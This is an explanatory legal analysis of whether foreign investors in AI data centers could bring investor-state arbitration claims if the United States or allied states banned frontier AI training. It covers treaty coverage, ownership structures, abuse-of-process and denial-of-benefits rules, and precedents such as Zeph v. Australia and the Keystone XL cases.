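# Investor-state claims over AI data centers after a ban on frontier training

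## What is investor-state arbitration, and why might a training ban lead to it?

Investor-state arbitration is a procedure in which a foreign investor sues the government of the country where it invested. Arbitrators, rather than that country's judges, decide the case. The right to sue usually comes from a treaty between the host state, where the investment is, and the home state, whose nationality the investor holds. Most of these are bilateral investment treaties (BITs), in which two states promise to protect each other's investors. More than 2,500 treaties give investors such rights, according to Lightfoot, Nascimbene and Kryvoi's *Technology-Based Disputes and Investment Treaty Arbitration* (2026). The UN trade and development body's *Update on investor–State arbitrations* (UNCTAD, 2026) lists 1,463 known cases up to the end of 2025, at least 56 of them from that year. Some arbitrations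 stay secret, so the true totals are probably higher.

Companies in mining, energy and infrastructure have used these treaties for decades. AI data centers resemble infrastructure in that the owner spends most of the money before the site opens and cannot move the site afterward. A training ban is a law or international agreement that forbids training AI models above a set threshold but still allows people to run existing ones. It would lower the value of some sites after their owners had spent the money, and foreign owners might then ask for compensation. No such ban is in force, and no tribunal has decided a claim over one. The procedure described here is settled law, but any statement about how tribunals would treat a training ban is inference from other industries.

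### How a claim runs

A state has to arbitrate only if it has agreed to. States usually agree in advance through an investment treaty, which makes a standing offer to every qualifying investor from the other state. An investor accepts the offer by filing a claim. The best-known venue is ICSID, the World Bank's center for investment disputes. Article 25 of the ICSID Convention, which Britain's *Arbitration (International Investment Disputes) Act 1966* reproduces, requires a legal dispute arising directly out of an investment, between a member state and a national of another member state, and written consent from both. Once both have consented, neither can withdraw that consent on its own, so a government that passed a training ban could not end a pending claim by leaving the treaty.

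The investor normally begins with a notice of dispute, and many treaties then require a waiting period of some months for negotiation. Some disputes end at this stage. Uber sent Colombia a notice in December 2019 after a government order against its ride-hailing service. A Colombian court revoked the order a few months later, and Lightfoot and colleagues report that no arbitration followed.

If talks fail, the investor files a request for arbitration. ICSID's secretary-general must register it unless the dispute is manifestly outside the center's jurisdiction. Registration takes three weeks on average, according to ICSID's *Overview of an Arbitration*. The parties then form a tribunal. By default, each side appoints one arbitrator and the two sides agree on a third, who presides. If the tribunal is still incomplete 90 days after registration, either side can ask ICSID's chairman to appoint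 the missing arbitrators.

The tribunal has to decide whether it has jurisdiction, either in a separate opening phase or together with the rest of the case. This depends on whether the claimant holds the right nationality and owns something that the treaty counts as an investment. ICSID tribunals often apply the Salini test, named after a 2001 decision in a case against Morocco. Its criteria are a contribution of money or assets, some risk, a long duration and a contribution to the host state's economy. Lightfoot and colleagues think that data centers which technology companies build or lease abroad would qualify under most BITs. That seems right for a physical campus. The hard jurisdictional cases in technology concern companies that serve a country over the internet with no office or server there.

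To establish liability, the investor must then show that the state broke a promise in the treaty, usually the promise not to expropriate without compensation or the promise of fair and equitable treatment, which protects against arbitrary or unfair conduct. If the investor succeeds, the tribunal calculates the loss and issues a reasoned award by majority vote. An ICSID award cannot be appealed. The losing side can ask a new committee to annul it, but only on five narrow grounds, such as corruption of an arbitrator or a manifest excess of the tribunal's powers. ICSID member states must enforce the sum awarded as they would a final judgment of their own courts.

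If a tribunal found that a training ban breached a treaty, it would usually order the state to pay compensation, and the state could keep the ban. Treaties signed by the United States also allow restitution, the return of property, which could matter if a government had seized chips, but a tribunal still cannot order the state to change its law. While a case is running, an ICSID tribunal may recommend interim measures to protect either side's rights, so an investor could ask for temporary relief from enforcement.

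Tribunals also do not have to follow earlier awards, as the Columbia Center on Sustainable Investment's *International Investment Treaties and Investor-State Dispute Settlement* explains. A party to a data center case could cite an award over a nuclear or coal phase-out, but the tribunal could decline to follow it.

Many treaties let the investor choose another set of rules, most often those of UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on trade law (a different body from UNCTAD). No permanent institution administers cases under these rules, so the parties run the case themselves or hire an institution to do it. The Salini test does not formally apply, but tribunals outside ICSID have still required an investment to involve contribution, duration and risk. National courts also have more say over the result, because they can refuse to enforce a non-ICSID award on limited grounds, including public policy.

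Investors bring most ICSID cases under treaties, but they can also bring them under contracts with the host state. HSF Kramer's *ICSID caseload statistics 2026* (2026) reports 60 new cases in the year to June 30, 2026, of which investors based 62% on BITs, 24% on other treaties and 8% on contracts with the host state. A data center owner whose contract with a government contains an arbitration clause may therefore be able to bring a case at ICSID even where no treaty exists.

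### Who holds what in an AI data center

An AI data center rarely has a single owner. A technology company may hold the site through a subsidiary, or a specialist developer may own it and lease out the capacity, according to *Data Centers in Dispute*, an alert from the law firm WilmerHale. Ownership can also be split within a campus. The Irish Times' *Blackstone Reit to buy Amazon data centres in $5bn deal* (2026) reports that a Blackstone property trust will own 13 newly built "powered shells" on two Amazon campuses. A powered shell is a building with an electricity supply but no computers, so the tenant brings the chips. The chips may belong to a separate equipment company, whose lenders take them as collateral. Another affiliate may hold the permits and the right to draw power from the grid. Shareholders own these companies, often through several layers of funds and holding companies,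 and banks, private credit funds and bondholders lend to them.

Investment treaties protect particular investors and their particular assets, rather than a data center as a whole. *AI Data Center Buildout*, a note to investors and lenders from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, recommends checking treaty protection separately for every entity and every financial instrument.

Suppose an Emirati fund owns a Luxembourg holding company, which owns a Delaware company, which owns a data center campus in Texas. A Japanese bank has lent the Delaware company money, and an American leasing firm owns the chips.

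- The Delaware company owns the campus but is itself American, so it cannot ordinarily sue the United States. The ICSID Convention makes an exception where the parties have agreed to treat a local company as foreign because foreigners control it.
- The Luxembourg company would need a treaty between Luxembourg and the United States. Even then, a denial-of-benefits clause might let the host state refuse protection to a company controlled from a third country.
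- The Emirati fund would need a treaty with the United Arab Emirates that covers indirect holdings.
- The Japanese bank would need a treaty with Japan that counts its loan as an investment. Many treaties list loans and bonds, but some exclude short-term commercial claims or debt without a minimum maturity.
- The leasing firm has no foreign nationality to rely on.

According to *Server wars*, a 2025 alert from the law firm White & Case, investors can generally structure their holdings to gain treaty protection in almost any jurisdiction, provided they finish before trouble with the host state begins. A tribunal may treat a later restructuring as an abuse of process, so a fund that moved its shares into a new holding company after a government had introduced a training ban would probably be too late.

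### Foreign money in the sites

The Gulf already has a large stake in American data centers. In July 2026, the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX completed the purchase of Aligned Data Centers with BlackRock's Global Infrastructure Partners and an investment vehicle called the Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Partnership. *BlackRock-MGX consortium commits $5bn for Aligned Data Centres after closing acquisition* (Rahman, 2026) reports an enterprise value of $40 billion and a further $5 billion commitment from the buyers. Telecompaper's *AIP, MGX and BlackRock's GIP complete Aligned Data Centers acquisition* reports that they bought all of the equity from funds managed by Australia's Macquarie and its co-investors, and that Aligned has 51 campuses. The $40 billion is a poor measure of what MGX itself could claim, because enterprise value includes the company's debt and every shareholder's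 stake.

Aligned is also an example of a company with several host states. It is based in Plano, Texas, but The Real Deal's *BlackRock, MGX investing $5B into Aligned Data Centers to supercharge growth* (2026) lists sites in Chile, Brazil and Mexico as well as in Dallas and Atlanta. If all four countries joined a training ban, MGX would need to look for a treaty with each of them.

In January 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate, a data center venture that planned to invest $500 billion over four years, and named SoftBank of Japan and MGX among its first equity funders. In February 2025 France and the United Arab Emirates announced a one-gigawatt AI campus in France, at a cost of €30 billion to €50 billion. Nebius, an Amsterdam-based company, announced in September 2025 that it would supply Microsoft with $17.4 billion of computing capacity from a site in Vineland, New Jersey. These figures come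 from the parties' own launch announcements and describe plans and a sales contract, so a tribunal would want to know what each investor had actually committed by the date of the ban.

American companies also invest abroad. Quinn Emanuel cites Microsoft's $15.2 billion investment in the United Arab Emirates and Google's $15 billion plan for an AI hub in India. If an international agreement led other governments to ban training, some of the claimants against them could be American.

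### Three versions of a ban

How much an investor loses depends on what the ban does to the site. Three versions cover most of the range:

- Version A: the state bans training above the threshold, but the site may continue with inference, the running of models that already exist.
- Version B: the site must close.
- Version C: the state, or a joint international project, takes over the hardware.

The same version of the ban can affect two asset holders on one campus very differently. The table gives the likely effects, which are inferences from who owns what, not tribunal findings.

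| Holder | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of land and building | Keeps the site; rent depends on whether the tenant still needs it | Keeps the property but must sell or convert it | Keeps the site unless the takeover includes it; the state may become the tenant |
| Owner of chips | Can use them for inference; resale prices may fall | Must sell them or ship them elsewhere | Loses them |
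| Holder of power rights | Keeps them, perhaps with less demand | May owe payments for power it cannot use | Depends on whether the state takes over the contracts |
| Shareholders | Keep a working business with lower expected profits | Keep a company with no business at that site | Keep a company without its main equipment |
| Lenders and bondholders | Safe while inference revenue covers the debt | Face possible default, with weaker collateral | May lose their collateral and have to rely on any compensation |

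Version A is the hardest to assess because the damage could range from slight to severe. A campus close to its users, with long contracts to serve existing models, might be barely affected. A remote cluster that one laboratory rented for its training runs could lose its only customer.

A real ban might resemble the published draft *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would prohibit new training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (the total number of arithmetic operations in a run) and monitor runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, some twenty times the proposed ceiling. Inspectors would check whether chips were being used for inference or training, and at first they would have ongoing physical access to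 the chips. In the terms used here, the draft is version A plus inspection. It is only a proposal, and no agreement of this kind is in force.

### The record of technology claims

Technology companies have brought few treaty claims so far. The study by Lightfoot and colleagues, which the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL) published with the law firm Cooley, lists 14 disputes since 2003. One, Uber's, never became an arbitration. Of the other 13, nine were still pending, two had settled, one claimant had discontinued its case, and one tribunal had ruled for the state in a dispute over Colombia's refusal to renew a company's concession to run the ".co" internet domain. These 13 cases are less than one percent of UNCTAD's 1,463 known treaty cases. None of them concerns an AI data center, and most do not involve new regulation.

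The disputes on the list that most resemble one over a training ban concern national security. Huawei is challenging Sweden's decision to exclude it from the country's 5G networks and is reportedly claiming more than $625 million. A group of Chinese investors wants $4.5 billion from Ukraine, whose authorities allegedly froze their purchase of shares in an aerospace company. The study also mentions Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker that has threatened the Netherlands with an $8 billion claim over an emergency order. These cases show that technology investors will contest security measures for large sums. They are less useful for judging whether a claim over a training ban would succeed on the merits, because each measure applied to a particular company or group of investors, whereas a training ban would apply to domestic and foreign operators alike.

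Lightfoot and colleagues suggest that the list is short partly because technology companies tend to prefer settlement to litigation. They predict that claims will rise, but two of the three authors practice at Cooley, and firms like it earn fees from such disputes, so the forecast deserves some caution. The law-firm alerts are more openly promotional. Quinn Emanuel's note carries the words "Attorney Advertising" on every page, and White & Case's alert closes by praising the firm's own arbitration practice. Their accounts of ownership and procedure are useful and easy to check against treaty texts, but their predictions of a wave of cases are partly marketing. Most of the claims they expect also differ from a challenge to a training ban. WilmerHale, for instance, singles out governments that revoke a project's permits after approving it or withdraw tax or energy incentives after investors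 have relied on them. A general ban on training fits neither description neatly, unless the state had also given a particular investor a specific assurance about what its site could do.

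## Which foreign investors have a treaty that lets them sue the United States?

MGX (United Arab Emirates), SoftBank (Japan) and Nebius (the Netherlands) could not challenge an American training ban through arbitration in their own names, because none of their home countries has a treaty with the United States that lets its investors start one. Investors from several other countries could, including Bahrain, Poland, Singapore and South Korea. A fund from a country without such a treaty can try to use one of these treaties by investing through a company in a country that has one. Several rules restrict this, and a $198 billion claim against Australia failed under one of them in 2025.

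### The treaty map

The United States had 39 bilateral investment treaties in force in March 2026, according to UNCTAD's *United States of America*, a country list of investment agreements. Most of the partners are developing or post-communist countries. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. International Investment Agreements (IIAs)* (2015), the US government mainly wanted to protect American companies in places with weak legal systems. It had less reason to seek treaties with rich countries whose courts it trusted. Those countries have the most capital to invest in American data centers.

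The International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide*, the US government's own list of these treaties, gives the total as 39 but names 41 countries. Two of them are Bolivia and Ecuador, whose treaties ended in 2012 and 2018, according to UNCTAD.

The United States has signed framework agreements on trade and investment with Gulf states, but agreements of this type commit officials to talk about trade and give investors no right to arbitrate. Saudi Arabia's agreement, from 2003, is in force. UNCTAD lists those signed by the UAE, Qatar and Kuwait in 2004 as not in force. The Gulf Cooperation Council, the bloc of six Gulf monarchies, signed another in 2012, which is not in force either.

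Japan came closer to having a usable treaty when it and the United States signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership in 2016, a 12-country trade deal with an investment chapter, but that agreement never took effect. UNCTAD lists only two U.S. agreements with Japan as in force, and they concern supply chains and the clean economy. It lists no bilateral investment treaty between the United States and any western European country. Japan and several European countries do have older friendship treaties with the United States that protect property, but only governments can bring disputes under them.

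The table shows where the main groups of investors stand.

| Investor's home | Agreement with the United States | Can the investor start an arbitration? |
|---|---|---|
| UAE, Qatar, Kuwait | Framework agreements, not in force | No |
| Saudi Arabia | Framework agreement, in force since 2003 | No |
| Japan | Supply-chain and clean-economy agreements | No |
| Western Europe | No BIT or investment chapter | No |
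| Canada | USMCA, the North American trade agreement | No |
| Australia | Trade agreement with an investment chapter | Only if the two governments create a procedure |
| Mexico | USMCA | Yes, with tight limits |
| Bahrain, Jordan | BITs, in force since 2001 and 2003 | Yes |
| Bulgaria, Croatia, Czechia, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania, Slovakia | BITs, all in force by 2001 | Yes |
| Oman, Singapore, South Korea | Trade agreements with investment chapters | Yes |

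Australia's trade agreement with the United States protects investors but has no established arbitration procedure, according to Aceris Law's *Which Foreign Investors Could Sue Trump’s United States in Arbitration?* (2025). If a dispute arises, the two governments only have to consult "with a view towards allowing such a claim".

When the USMCA replaced NAFTA in July 2020, Canadian investors lost their right to bring treaty claims against the United States, while Mexican investors kept a narrower one. *Investment Treaty Arbitration* (Jaffe, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) explains that full protection goes only to investors who hold government contracts in certain sectors, such as power generation, telecommunications and other infrastructure. Other Mexican investors must first pursue remedies in US courts. The USMCA also limits arbitration over indirect expropriation. This is a serious handicap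 here, because a ban that left owners with their sites but took away most of the value would naturally lead to that type of claim.

The list of countries whose investors can sue the United States under a treaty has changed little recently. Malaysia and Cambodia signed trade agreements with the United States in October 2025, but neither was in force by March 2026, and UNCTAD records no investment chapter in either. Jaffe and colleagues, writing in early 2025, found no sign that the United States intended to leave any of its investment treaties. After a BIT's first ten years, either side can end it with one year's written notice, although the American model treaty then protects existing investments for another ten years.

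In the Texas example, nobody connected with the campus could take the United States to treaty arbitration, because none of the Emirati fund, the Luxembourg holding company and the Japanese bank has a treaty that allows it. A Bahraini or Singaporean fund with the same stake could. Under the BITs, a fund would have to choose its forum early because, according to the International Trade Administration's guide, an investor who takes the dispute to local courts can no longer arbitrate it.

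### Investing through Singapore

A Gulf fund that wants treaty protection in the United States can put a company from a treaty country into its ownership chain. With Singapore, the structure would work like this:

1. The fund sets up a company in Singapore and puts capital into it.
2. The Singapore company buys a Delaware company, which owns a data center campus in Texas.
3. The United States adopts a training ban and the campus loses much of its value.
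4. The Singapore company files a claim under the US–Singapore trade agreement. The fund itself is not a party to the case.
5. If the tribunal awards compensation, the United States pays the Singapore company, which can pass the money up to the fund as a dividend.

The Delaware layer should not prevent a claim. Most American BITs cover investments that an investor owns or controls "directly or indirectly", as the International Trade Administration notes, and the Singapore agreement does too. The Singapore company could therefore claim for a campus two levels below it.

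Indirect ownership only helps an investor that already has a treaty. A Bahraini fund could hold its Texas campus through Luxembourg and Delaware and still sue under the Bahrain treaty. An Emirati fund has no treaty to sue under, so the Singapore company has to be the claimant, and the United States would concentrate its objections on that company.

### Has the holding company invested anything?

The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Zeph Investments Pte Ltd v. The Commonwealth of Australia* (2025) is the most useful recent test of holding an investment through a Singapore company. Zeph belonged to the Australian businessman Clive Palmer, whose mining company Mineralogy had a long-running dispute with the state of Western Australia. Palmer's group created a New Zealand company in late 2018 and Zeph in January 2019, and placed both in the ownership chain between Palmer and Mineralogy. In August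 2020 Western Australia passed a law that cancelled two arbitral awards in Mineralogy's favor. Zeph then sued Australia under a regional trade agreement that includes Singapore.

Zeph had acquired all of Mineralogy's shares from the New Zealand company in exchange for about six million newly issued Zeph shares. At the time, Zeph's only asset was one Singapore dollar of share capital, according to the Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Zeph Investments v. Australia* (2026).

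The tribunal ruled unanimously that it had no jurisdiction. The treaty protected a company that "seeks to make, is making, or has made an investment", and the arbitrators held that this required the investor to commit resources, whether money, technology, know-how or labor, and not just own an investment. Zeph's own shares were worthless when it handed them over, so it had paid nothing. The tribunal also rejected two fallback arguments. Zeph's actions as a shareholder did not count as active management, and it could not claim to have reinvested Mineralogy's retained profits, because Mineralogy had never declared them as dividends and Zeph had no right to them.

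Australia's attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, announced in *International Tribunal rejects Clive Palmer's claim against Australia* that Zeph had to pay A$13.6 million toward Australia's costs. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court upheld the decision on June 15, 2026, according to Transnational Dispute Management's *Zeph Investments Pte Ltd v The Commonwealth of Australia* (2026).

The award is an uncertain guide to a claim against the United States, because it rests partly on the wording of one treaty and some tribunals have been less strict. In Addiko v. Montenegro, the arbitrators accepted that an investor could "make" an investment by acquiring it, even for nothing, although that investor had put in capital later. According to the Kluwer Arbitration Blog, the majority of another tribunal accepted, with considerable reluctance, a purchase price of $50. But American treaties give a shell company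 little help on this point. The US model treaty of 2012 lists the commitment of capital among the characteristics of an investment, so the United States could make much the same argument as Australia did.

The first step therefore matters most for the Gulf fund. A Singapore company that receives real equity and pays for the Delaware shares from its own account has probably made a contribution. If the fund had bought the campus directly and later added a Singapore company to the ownership chain through a share swap, it would be in Zeph's position.

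### Denial of benefits

Even a holding company that has paid for its investment can lose protection if it does nothing else in its home state. The 2012 US model treaty lets the host state deny the treaty's benefits to a company that has no substantial business activities in its home state and is owned or controlled by people or companies from a third country or from the host state itself. The host state can also deny benefits if the owners come from a country with which it has no diplomatic relations or with which it restricts transactions. American treaties usually follow the model in force when they were negotiated, according to Jaffe and colleagues, so the wording varies somewhat and a real claim would depend on the exact clause.

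The second condition is easy to meet against the Gulf fund, because the fund controls the Singapore company and the UAE is a third country. American officials would often already know who controls such a company, since CFIUS, the government's foreign investment committee, reviews deals that give foreigners control of critical infrastructure, including data centers.

The remaining question is what counts as substance in Singapore, which the model treaty does not define. In Pac Rim v. El Salvador, a Canadian mining group had moved a subsidiary from the Cayman Islands to Nevada, and the subsidiary then sued El Salvador under the Central American trade agreement with the United States. The tribunal ruled in 2012 that El Salvador could deny the subsidiary the agreement's benefits. It accepted that a genuine holding company may do little besides own shares, but expected one to have features such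 as a working board, a continuous physical presence and a bank account. The tribunal also allowed El Salvador to invoke the clause after the arbitration had begun, so a Gulf fund could not assume it was safe just because Washington had raised no objection before the ban.

Australia made a similar argument against Zeph. In a pleading published by the Permanent Court of Arbitration, it argued that Zeph had no "substantive business operations" in Singapore on August 13, 2020, the day Western Australia's law took effect. The tribunal did not need to decide the point. If later tribunals test for business operations on the day a law takes effect, a fund that rents an office and hires staff in Singapore after a training ban takes effect will have acted too late.

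A Gulf fund with a real regional business would find this easier. If its Singapore office employed an investment team, managed holdings across Asia and decided for itself to buy the Texas campus, the United States could still argue that the activities were not substantial, but its case would be much weaker than El Salvador's. Bahrain or Oman might suit some Gulf funds better than Singapore, because the funds may already have banks, offices or subsidiaries there.

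### When does a dispute become foreseeable?

Abuse of process is a separate objection that depends mainly on timing. The leading case is Philip Morris v. Australia. Australia announced in April 2010 that it would require plain packaging for cigarettes. In February 2011 the Philip Morris group transferred its Australian business to a Hong Kong affiliate, which could use a treaty between Hong Kong and Australia. Parliament passed the packaging law later that year, and the affiliate sued.

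In 2015 the tribunal refused to hear the claim. It held that an investor abuses the process if it restructures to gain treaty protection when a specific dispute is already foreseeable. A dispute is foreseeable, under the tribunal's definition, when there is a reasonable prospect that a measure that could lead to a treaty claim will materialize. Philip Morris said it had tax and other business reasons for the transfer, but the tribunal found that it made the transfer mainly to bring the claim.

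The Pac Rim tribunal set a higher bar for the state, asking whether the investor could foresee a specific dispute as a very high probability. El Salvador lost its abuse objection, though it won on denial of benefits. The choice between the two tests could decide a data center case, because a training ban might be politically possible for years before it became very likely.

No tribunal has applied either test to AI regulation, so what follows is inference. A proposal from researchers, such as the 2025 draft agreement, probably does not make a dispute foreseeable. People have called for limits on AI training for years, and if that were enough, almost any restructuring in the industry would look abusive. If the US government formally announced that it intended to ban training above a threshold, the situation would be very close to the facts of Philip Morris. A claim by a fund that moved its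 shares to Singapore the following month would probably fail, even if Congress took another year to pass the law.

The hard cases lie in between. Many bills in Congress never become law, so a bill alone would be weak evidence, but one that the president supported and a committee had approved might create a reasonable prospect. It is harder to judge the opening of international negotiations. Governments can negotiate for years without agreeing on anything, and an investor could reasonably say that it had no idea whether the result would ban training, require licenses or just set up inspections. That argument would be hard to defend once the United States had signed a text containing a ban.

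The objection also depends on which dispute the investor could foresee. An announced training ban that still allowed inference would not necessarily make a government takeover of chips foreseeable. If the government later took over the chips without warning, a fund that had restructured between the ban and the takeover might still be able to claim for them.

### Sovereign wealth funds

Governments own many of the Gulf's largest investors, and ICSID does not hear claims by one state against another. To bring a claim there, a government's own investment fund would have to count as a *national* of its state.

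A state-owned company can usually bring a claim. The standard test comes from Aron Broches, the World Bank lawyer who led the drafting of the ICSID Convention. He proposed that a state-owned company should qualify unless it acts as an agent of its government or performs an essentially governmental function.

In CSOB v. Slovakia, a bank majority-owned by the Czech state sued over loans connected with its restructuring after the breakup of Czechoslovakia. Slovakia argued that the bank was carrying out state policy. The tribunal held in 1999 that it had to consider the nature of the bank's activities rather than their purpose, and that the activities were commercial. In BUCG v. Yemen, decided in 2017, a Chinese state-owned builder had contracted to build an airport terminal in Sana'a. Yemen emphasized the Chinese state's control over the company. The tribunal looked instead at the company's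 role in that project, found that it was working as an ordinary commercial contractor, and let the claim proceed.

Under this approach, most data center investments by sovereign wealth funds should pass. Buying a data center operator such as Aligned for its rental income is a commercial activity, even if Abu Dhabi also hopes to gain influence in AI. A state would have a better argument against a fund that had built a campus to carry out an agreement between two governments, with officials choosing the site and the customers.

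A fund might also avoid the question by bringing its claim under the UNCITRAL rules, which have no equivalent of ICSID's nationality requirement. The treaty's definition of an investor would then matter more, and the US model treaty's definition expressly includes state enterprises and the partner state itself.

The main obstacle for MGX is that the UAE has no treaty with the United States that would let it sue. The test matters more for state investors such as Singapore's GIC and Temasek or Bahrain's Mumtalakat, whose home countries have one.

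### The American record and Keystone XL

The United States has never lost an investor-state case, at least on the public record. The Congressional Research Service counted 17 cases against it by 2015, none of them decided for the investor. Jaffe and colleagues reported in 2025 that it still had not lost one.

The largest recent claim concerned a political decision that stopped a private infrastructure project, so it somewhat resembles a dispute over a training ban. TC Energy, a Canadian company, brought a NAFTA claim in 2016 after the US government refused a permit for its Keystone XL oil pipeline, but later withdrew the claim. The government issued a permit in 2019, and President Biden revoked it in January 2021. TC Energy then sought $15 billion, according to Public Citizen, an American advocacy group that opposes this type of arbitration.

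But NAFTA had ended on July 1, 2020, six months before the revocation. Its replacement, the USMCA, let investors bring claims about "legacy investments" for three more years. TC Energy took this to mean that NAFTA's protections continued for those three years, but the United States said it only gave investors more time to sue over government actions taken before NAFTA ended.

In ICSID's *TC Energy Corporation and TransCanada Pipelines Limited v. United States of America* (2024), two of the three arbitrators agreed with the United States that the USMCA had extended the governments' consent to arbitrate but not the underlying promises to investors, so by January 2021 there was no NAFTA obligation left to breach. The tribunal dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction and ordered TC Energy to pay about $1.48 million in costs.

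The third arbitrator, Henri Alvarez, dissented, and his dissent makes the result look closer than the American record suggests. Alvarez thought the plain wording covered any claim brought within the three years about a legacy investment. He also cited an email in which the lead US negotiator on the investment chapter had written, "we intended the annex to cover measures in existence before AND after" the new treaty took effect. The majority gave the email no weight because it was an internal American message, written after the signing, that Canada and Mexico had never seen.

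TC Energy also argued that the United States had induced it to drop its 2016 claim by promising a new permit, and then revoked the permit once NAFTA had ended. Any investor negotiating with a government over a ban might note this argument. The tribunal replied that the company was not suing over the events of 2016, and that it had lost its claim simply because the revocation came after the treaty ended. TC Energy maintained afterward, in its *Media statement* (2024), that political considerations had driven the revocation. No tribunal has ruled on whether they did, or on whether the United States would have owed compensation under a treaty still in force.

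A second Keystone claim came from the Alberta Petroleum Marketing Commission, a public body that had helped finance the pipeline. It wants $1.14 billion, according to *US Says $1B Keystone XL Pipeline Claim Must Be Axed* (Goldberg, 2025). ICSID announced a jurisdiction hearing for September 2025 in *Alberta Petroleum Marketing Commission v. United States of America*. The United States repeated its objection about timing and also argued, in a filing that ICSID has published, that Alberta's complicated financing arrangements with TC Energy were not an investment in the United States. Lenders to data centers could expect the same objection, particularly if they had lent to a foreign parent company rather than to the American company that owned the site.

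The United States has never lost an investor-state case, but that record is only modest evidence about how claims over a training ban would fare. Many of the past cases arose under NAFTA, which no longer exists, and the Keystone award depended on a transition clause that other treaties do not contain. The award's reasoning about dates applies more widely, because a state can breach a treaty only while the treaty's obligations still bind it. If the United States ended a trade agreement that had no sunset clause and then adopted a training ban, investors who had relied on that agreement would probably have no claim. Investors under a BIT with a ten-year sunset clause could still bring one if the ban came within ten years of the BIT's termination.

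## Which investors could sue allied host states, and does the Energy Charter Treaty help?

Some American allies are easier to sue than the United States. The Emirati investor MGX has no treaty claim over its American sites, but the UAE has bilateral investment treaties in force with the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Japan. In France and Germany, the only treaty Japanese investors might be able to use is the Energy Charter Treaty (ECT), a 1994 agreement that protects foreign investment in the energy sector. The ECT probably does not cover an ordinary data center, but it could cover a power plant that supplies one, provided the owner comes from a member state and acquired the plant before the host state left the treaty.

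### Five allied hosts

The table shows which investors have a treaty that might support a claim. The dates for the UAE come from UNCTAD's *United Arab Emirates*. "Older energy assets" are those the investor already held when its home state or the host state left the ECT.

| Host | Investor from the UAE | Investor from Japan | Investor from an EU state |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | BIT, in force since 1993 | CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement; ECT for older energy assets | ECT for older energy assets; BITs with Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovenia |
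| France | BIT, in force since 1995 | ECT for older energy assets | None that EU law accepts |
| Germany | BIT, in force since 1999 | ECT for older energy assets | None that EU law accepts |
| Norway | None | None | A few older BITs, mainly with eastern European states |
| Japan | BIT, in force since 2020 | Not applicable | ECT for energy assets, but only older ones if the home state has left |

Most bilateral investment treaties (BITs) let investors take the host state to arbitration, but some from the 1980s and 1990s allow this only for disputes over the amount of compensation for an expropriation. A fund would therefore have to check a treaty's exact wording before relying on it.

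A bilateral investment treaty covers investments in general, so an Emirati fund would not need to show any connection with energy. If France banned training at the one-gigawatt campus that it and the UAE announced in February 2025, an Emirati owner could bring a claim under the France–UAE treaty. France might answer that the campus carries out a deal between two governments, the situation in which a state-owned fund is most likely to fail ICSID's nationality test.

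Each Gulf state has its own set of treaties, so a Saudi or Qatari fund cannot sue under the UAE's. UNCTAD's *United Kingdom* lists bilateral investment treaties in force with Bahrain and Oman. Britain signed treaties with Qatar and Kuwait in 2009, but neither has taken effect, and the list shows none with Saudi Arabia.

A new trade agreement may soon fill these gaps. Britain and the six Gulf monarchies concluded negotiations on May 20, 2026, and the UK government's *UK-Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC) trade deal* (2026) confirms that the agreement includes investor-state arbitration. The summary mostly describes this as protection for British investors in the Gulf, but investment chapters normally protect investors from both sides. The agreement will replace Britain's BITs with Oman and Bahrain and leave the one with the UAE in place. UNCTAD lists it as signed on May 20, but according to the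 government's summary of the same date, the legal text was unfinished and the agreement had not yet been signed. Either way, it is not yet in force, so a Saudi fund could not use it to challenge a training ban that Britain adopted tomorrow.

Most other recent trade agreements among these countries, including the EU's agreement with Japan, Britain's 2020 agreement with Japan and the EU–UK Trade and Cooperation Agreement, leave disputes to the governments and do not provide for investor arbitration. The exception is the CPTPP, the Pacific agreement that replaced the Trans-Pacific Partnership after the United States withdrew in 2017. *Does the EU's Exit From the Energy Charter Treaty Foreshadow the Demise of ISDS?* (Gantz, 2024) describes the original partnership's arbitration provisions as traditional, and the CPTPP kept most of them. Japan is a founding member, and Britain has since joined.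 SoftBank could therefore probably bring a claim over a data center in Britain, although it could not bring one over a data center in Texas. It would have to deal with a clause, also carried over from the earlier agreement, under which non-discriminatory regulation for public welfare is indirect expropriation only in rare circumstances.

Norway is the hardest of the five to sue. It has no bilateral investment treaty with the UAE or Japan, and it never became a full party to the Energy Charter Treaty. It belongs to the European Free Trade Association, which has a free trade agreement with the Gulf states, but that agreement is not an investment treaty.

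### Who belongs to the Energy Charter Treaty

Gantz notes that the Energy Charter Treaty is one of the few treaties under which investors from one rich country can sue another. Western European governments negotiated it after the Cold War to protect their companies' energy investments in the former Soviet bloc, but it required each member to protect investors from every other member, and by 2022 Spain had faced 51 claims.

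Japan ratified the treaty in July 2002 and has been a party since that October, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *The Energy Charter Treaty*. The United States took part in the 1994 conference and recorded a declaration about how it would apply the investment rules, but never signed the treaty. The Energy Charter organization lists the United States and the UAE as observers, a status for countries that have signed only political declarations. It does not list Saudi Arabia, Qatar or Kuwait at all.

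Investors therefore cannot use the ECT against the United States, and Gulf funds cannot use it in their own names. A fund could try to hold a European power plant through a company in a member state, but the ECT has a denial-of-benefits clause that applies much the same test of substantial business activities as the American treaties.

An investor from a member state of the Energy Charter Treaty has an easy route into arbitration. It must first request a friendly settlement and wait three months. It may then choose among the host's courts, any procedure the two sides previously agreed on, and international arbitration. Members consent unconditionally to arbitration in advance, but those listed in one of the treaty's annexes withhold that consent if the investor has already taken the dispute to the courts or the agreed procedure.

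### Is a data center an energy investment?

The *Energy Charter Treaty (ECT)* (1994) defines an investment as "every kind of asset" that an investor owns or controls, directly or indirectly, but the asset must be "associated with an Economic Activity in the Energy Sector". The treaty defines such an activity as finding, extracting, refining, producing, storing, transporting over land, distributing, trading or selling energy materials and products, which include electricity, or distributing heat to multiple premises.

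The *Energy Charter Treaty, with annexes, and Protocol on Energy Efficiency* (1994) also contains a list of examples agreed by the negotiating governments, including building and running power stations, operating grids and pipelines, and selling fuel. Nothing on the list resembles a data center, and no tribunal has ruled on one, so the applications below are interpretations of the text.

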